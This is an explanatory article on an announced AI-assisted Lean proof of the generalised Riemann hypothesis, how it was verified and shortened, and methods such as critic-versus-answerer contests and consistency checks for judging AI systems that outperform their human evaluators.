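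The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The generalised version extends it to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. These describe, for example, how evenly the primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method proves a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

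The repeats make the method powerful, but mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge found a simplified setting where a version of the argument worked and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for primes. They then used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and each link took the place of one repeat. Claude suggested that for primes up to *X* the chain should have about √*X* links, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million.

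*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) describes how the rest of the argument works:

1. The chains, together with other modern number theory, limit how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. The limit holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to a million, and there are such stretches as far out as you like.
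2. A zero to the right of the line at ½ would push the count above that limit somewhere in a late enough stretch, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The first step contains nearly all the difficulty.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, chose the analogy and guided the search, so the human contribution was much larger than in most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have required his expertise, but also quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge acknowledged that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used, so even he could not explain the whole proof when he released it.

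### Checking 175,187 files

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 175,187 files of Lean code, with a short note in place of a paper. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof because the files compile, several checkers accept them, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem they prove is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Experts had vetted that statement before anyone had a proof.

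In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that nanoda checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both mathematicians used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run their checks, and Claude also wrote con-leche. But people wrote nanoda and Lean's official kernel, and anyone can repeat the checks.

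People still have to read the theorem statements, which take up only twenty-odd lines. The release supplied its own statements for the Dirichlet functions, so those had not been through Mathlib's vetting. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. The release correctly excludes the edges of the strip from 0 to 1, since some of these functions have zeros where the real part is 0, and a statement that included the edges would be false.

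Reading a theorem is easy compared with reading its proof. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) calls believing a Lean-verified result "basically an appeal to authority" for anyone who has not studied the proof. Most mathematicians already rely on authority for theorems outside their field, but until recently at least a few specialists normally understood the proof.

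### Efforts to understand the proof

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. Specialists could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

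Alpöge wrote that he was releasing only the Lean version because the written-out proof was an unreadable document of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the document as long as he could. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone could read closely.

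Volunteers who tried to shorten the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The rest builds the tools that the argument uses, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

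Rewriting the proof worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide. Both prove the same five theorems as the original, and the shorter version passed six checkers in five hours.

Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' models. It explains the argument for the zeta function in more traditional language, but it is unfinished and still relies on 13 unproved hypotheses about the construction. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Two weeks after the release, people had an outline of the argument and could explain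 parts of it, but no one had published a complete account for human readers.

A proof that people can follow may still contain errors. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers using AI models had pointed out problems in it. Another specialist had already been reading the draft for months.

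### When no one can write the answer key

Most questions don't have answers that Lean can check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, ask how anyone could compare AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to mark. They describe four conditions, any of which can make ordinary benchmarks fail:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
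- People can't confirm a proposed reference answer.
- People can't judge a whole solution.
- People can't tell whether a question is difficult or just badly worded.

Marro and colleagues' approach relies on the fact that finding an error can be easier than confirming that a whole answer is correct. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes a claim on page 12. The researchers call such evidence a witness, and they require that a person be able to check it by looking at only a small part of the answer.

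The test is a contest between two models. For each question:

1. One model writes the question and its own answer.
2. The other model can object that the question is badly posed or the answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. The second model answers the question, and loses if it gives up.
4. The first model either accepts the answer or points to a specific fault, such as a false step or a gap that makes the answer impossible to verify.
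5. If there is a dispute, the two can debate it for up to five turns each. The other models then vote, and people decide if the vote is not unanimous.

Nobody rates the difficulty of the questions in advance. Instead, a statistical model estimates it from the results, along with each system's ability:

Pr(the answer survives) = σ(β − θ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here β is the ability of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. If they are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving. If β is higher by 2, the chance is 88%, and if it is lower by 2, the chance is 12%. The difficulty is the sum of two numbers, one for how hard the questions written by the same model usually are and one for how much this question differs from them. The results therefore also rank the models by how hard their questions usually are.

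Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas, for a planned total of 352. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. People with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours on the disputes that the models could not settle unanimously.

The resulting ability estimates correlated well with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical ranking). They also correctly predicted 92% of results on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. But this is a fairly easy test, because the eight models ranged from obsolete to the best available at the time. The top four, which are the models a new benchmark most needs to distinguish, ended up close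 together.

The team also wanted to know whether judges can assess models much stronger than themselves. Nobody can test this directly with people, so the team used weak models as judges. GPT-3.5, the worst at answering, agreed with the human verdicts 93% of the time, and the rankings hardly changed when models replaced the human judges. However, the percentages appear to come from only 61 disputes, and the human judges were allowed to use language models themselves. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people could judge a system whose individual steps they can't follow.

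### Surviving criticism and being correct

The formula gives the chance that an answer survives, not the chance that it is correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a critic never persuades the judges to reject a correct one. All 70 then survive, but how many of the 30 wrong answers also survive depends on how well the critic finds mistakes.

| Mistakes the critic finds | Wrong answers that survive | Share of surviving answers that are correct |
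|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 of 30 | 92% |
| 10% | 27 of 30 | 72% |

In the second case, 97 of the 100 answers pass the critic's check, so the system looks better because the critic is worse. People who can't follow the answers have no direct way to tell which case they are in. If the two models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the critic may never detect it.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that later critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not. Their method also works only where wrong answers contain faults that someone can point to. A false general claim about numbers has a counterexample, but there may be no single sentence that refutes a mistaken explanation of a war. A Lean proof gives a much stronger guarantee, because Lean checks every step whether or not anyone thinks to question it.

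### Consistency checks

Another approach is to compare a system's answers with each other. If a forecaster says that a party has a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it, at least one forecast is wrong, and you don't need to know anything about politics to see this.

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, by giving it pairs of equivalent chess positions. For example, a position and its mirror image are equivalent if neither player can castle any more. The program sometimes gave the two positions opposite evaluations. A beginner could therefore prove that it had made a mistake without knowing which evaluation was wrong or what the best move was.

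The AI judges that changed their verdicts on novelty when researchers reworded the instructions failed a similar check. But passing such a check proves little, because a program that called every chess position equal would also be consistent. Consistency checks can reveal mistakes in a system that outperforms its judges, but they can't establish that it does.

### Whether an unreadable proof shows superior reasoning

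When Alpöge released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could have confirmed it without a machine. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics. That may be right, but the proof's length and obscurity are not evidence that AI has overtaken people or that Claude reasons at a level they can't reach.

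| Theorem | First Lean version | Shortened version | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines | About 200,000 lines | By people |
| Unit distance | 1.2 million lines | | 18 pages, by AI |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | | By people |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | About 76,000 lines | Incomplete |

A proof's length in Lean mainly reflects how much it has to build from scratch and how much effort went into shortening it. Sernau's team removed more than 99% of the lines in the Riemann proof within five days. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost as long as the Riemann proof originally was, although number theorists have understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s. The unit distance proof also became enormous in Lean, but mathematicians could follow the written version.

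Poor writing explains some of the rest. theHigherGeometer relays a comment that even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read. According to the comment, Claude produced a clearer version of the Unique Games proof when someone asked for one. OpenAI could have done the same before publishing.

An unreadable proof may also contain mostly familiar ideas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, Claude's proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and the comparison may underrate the idea of using theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. But it suggests a plausible way for a system to produce a proof that no person would have written, which is to combine more existing theory than any one person knows.

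Claude helped solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years. That is better evidence of superior ability than the difficulty of following the proof, and it would be just as impressive if the proof were short and clear. In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages. A proof's difficulty would be evidence of reasoning beyond people only if specialists had a well-written version, spent years studying it with good teachers, and still could not see why it worked.
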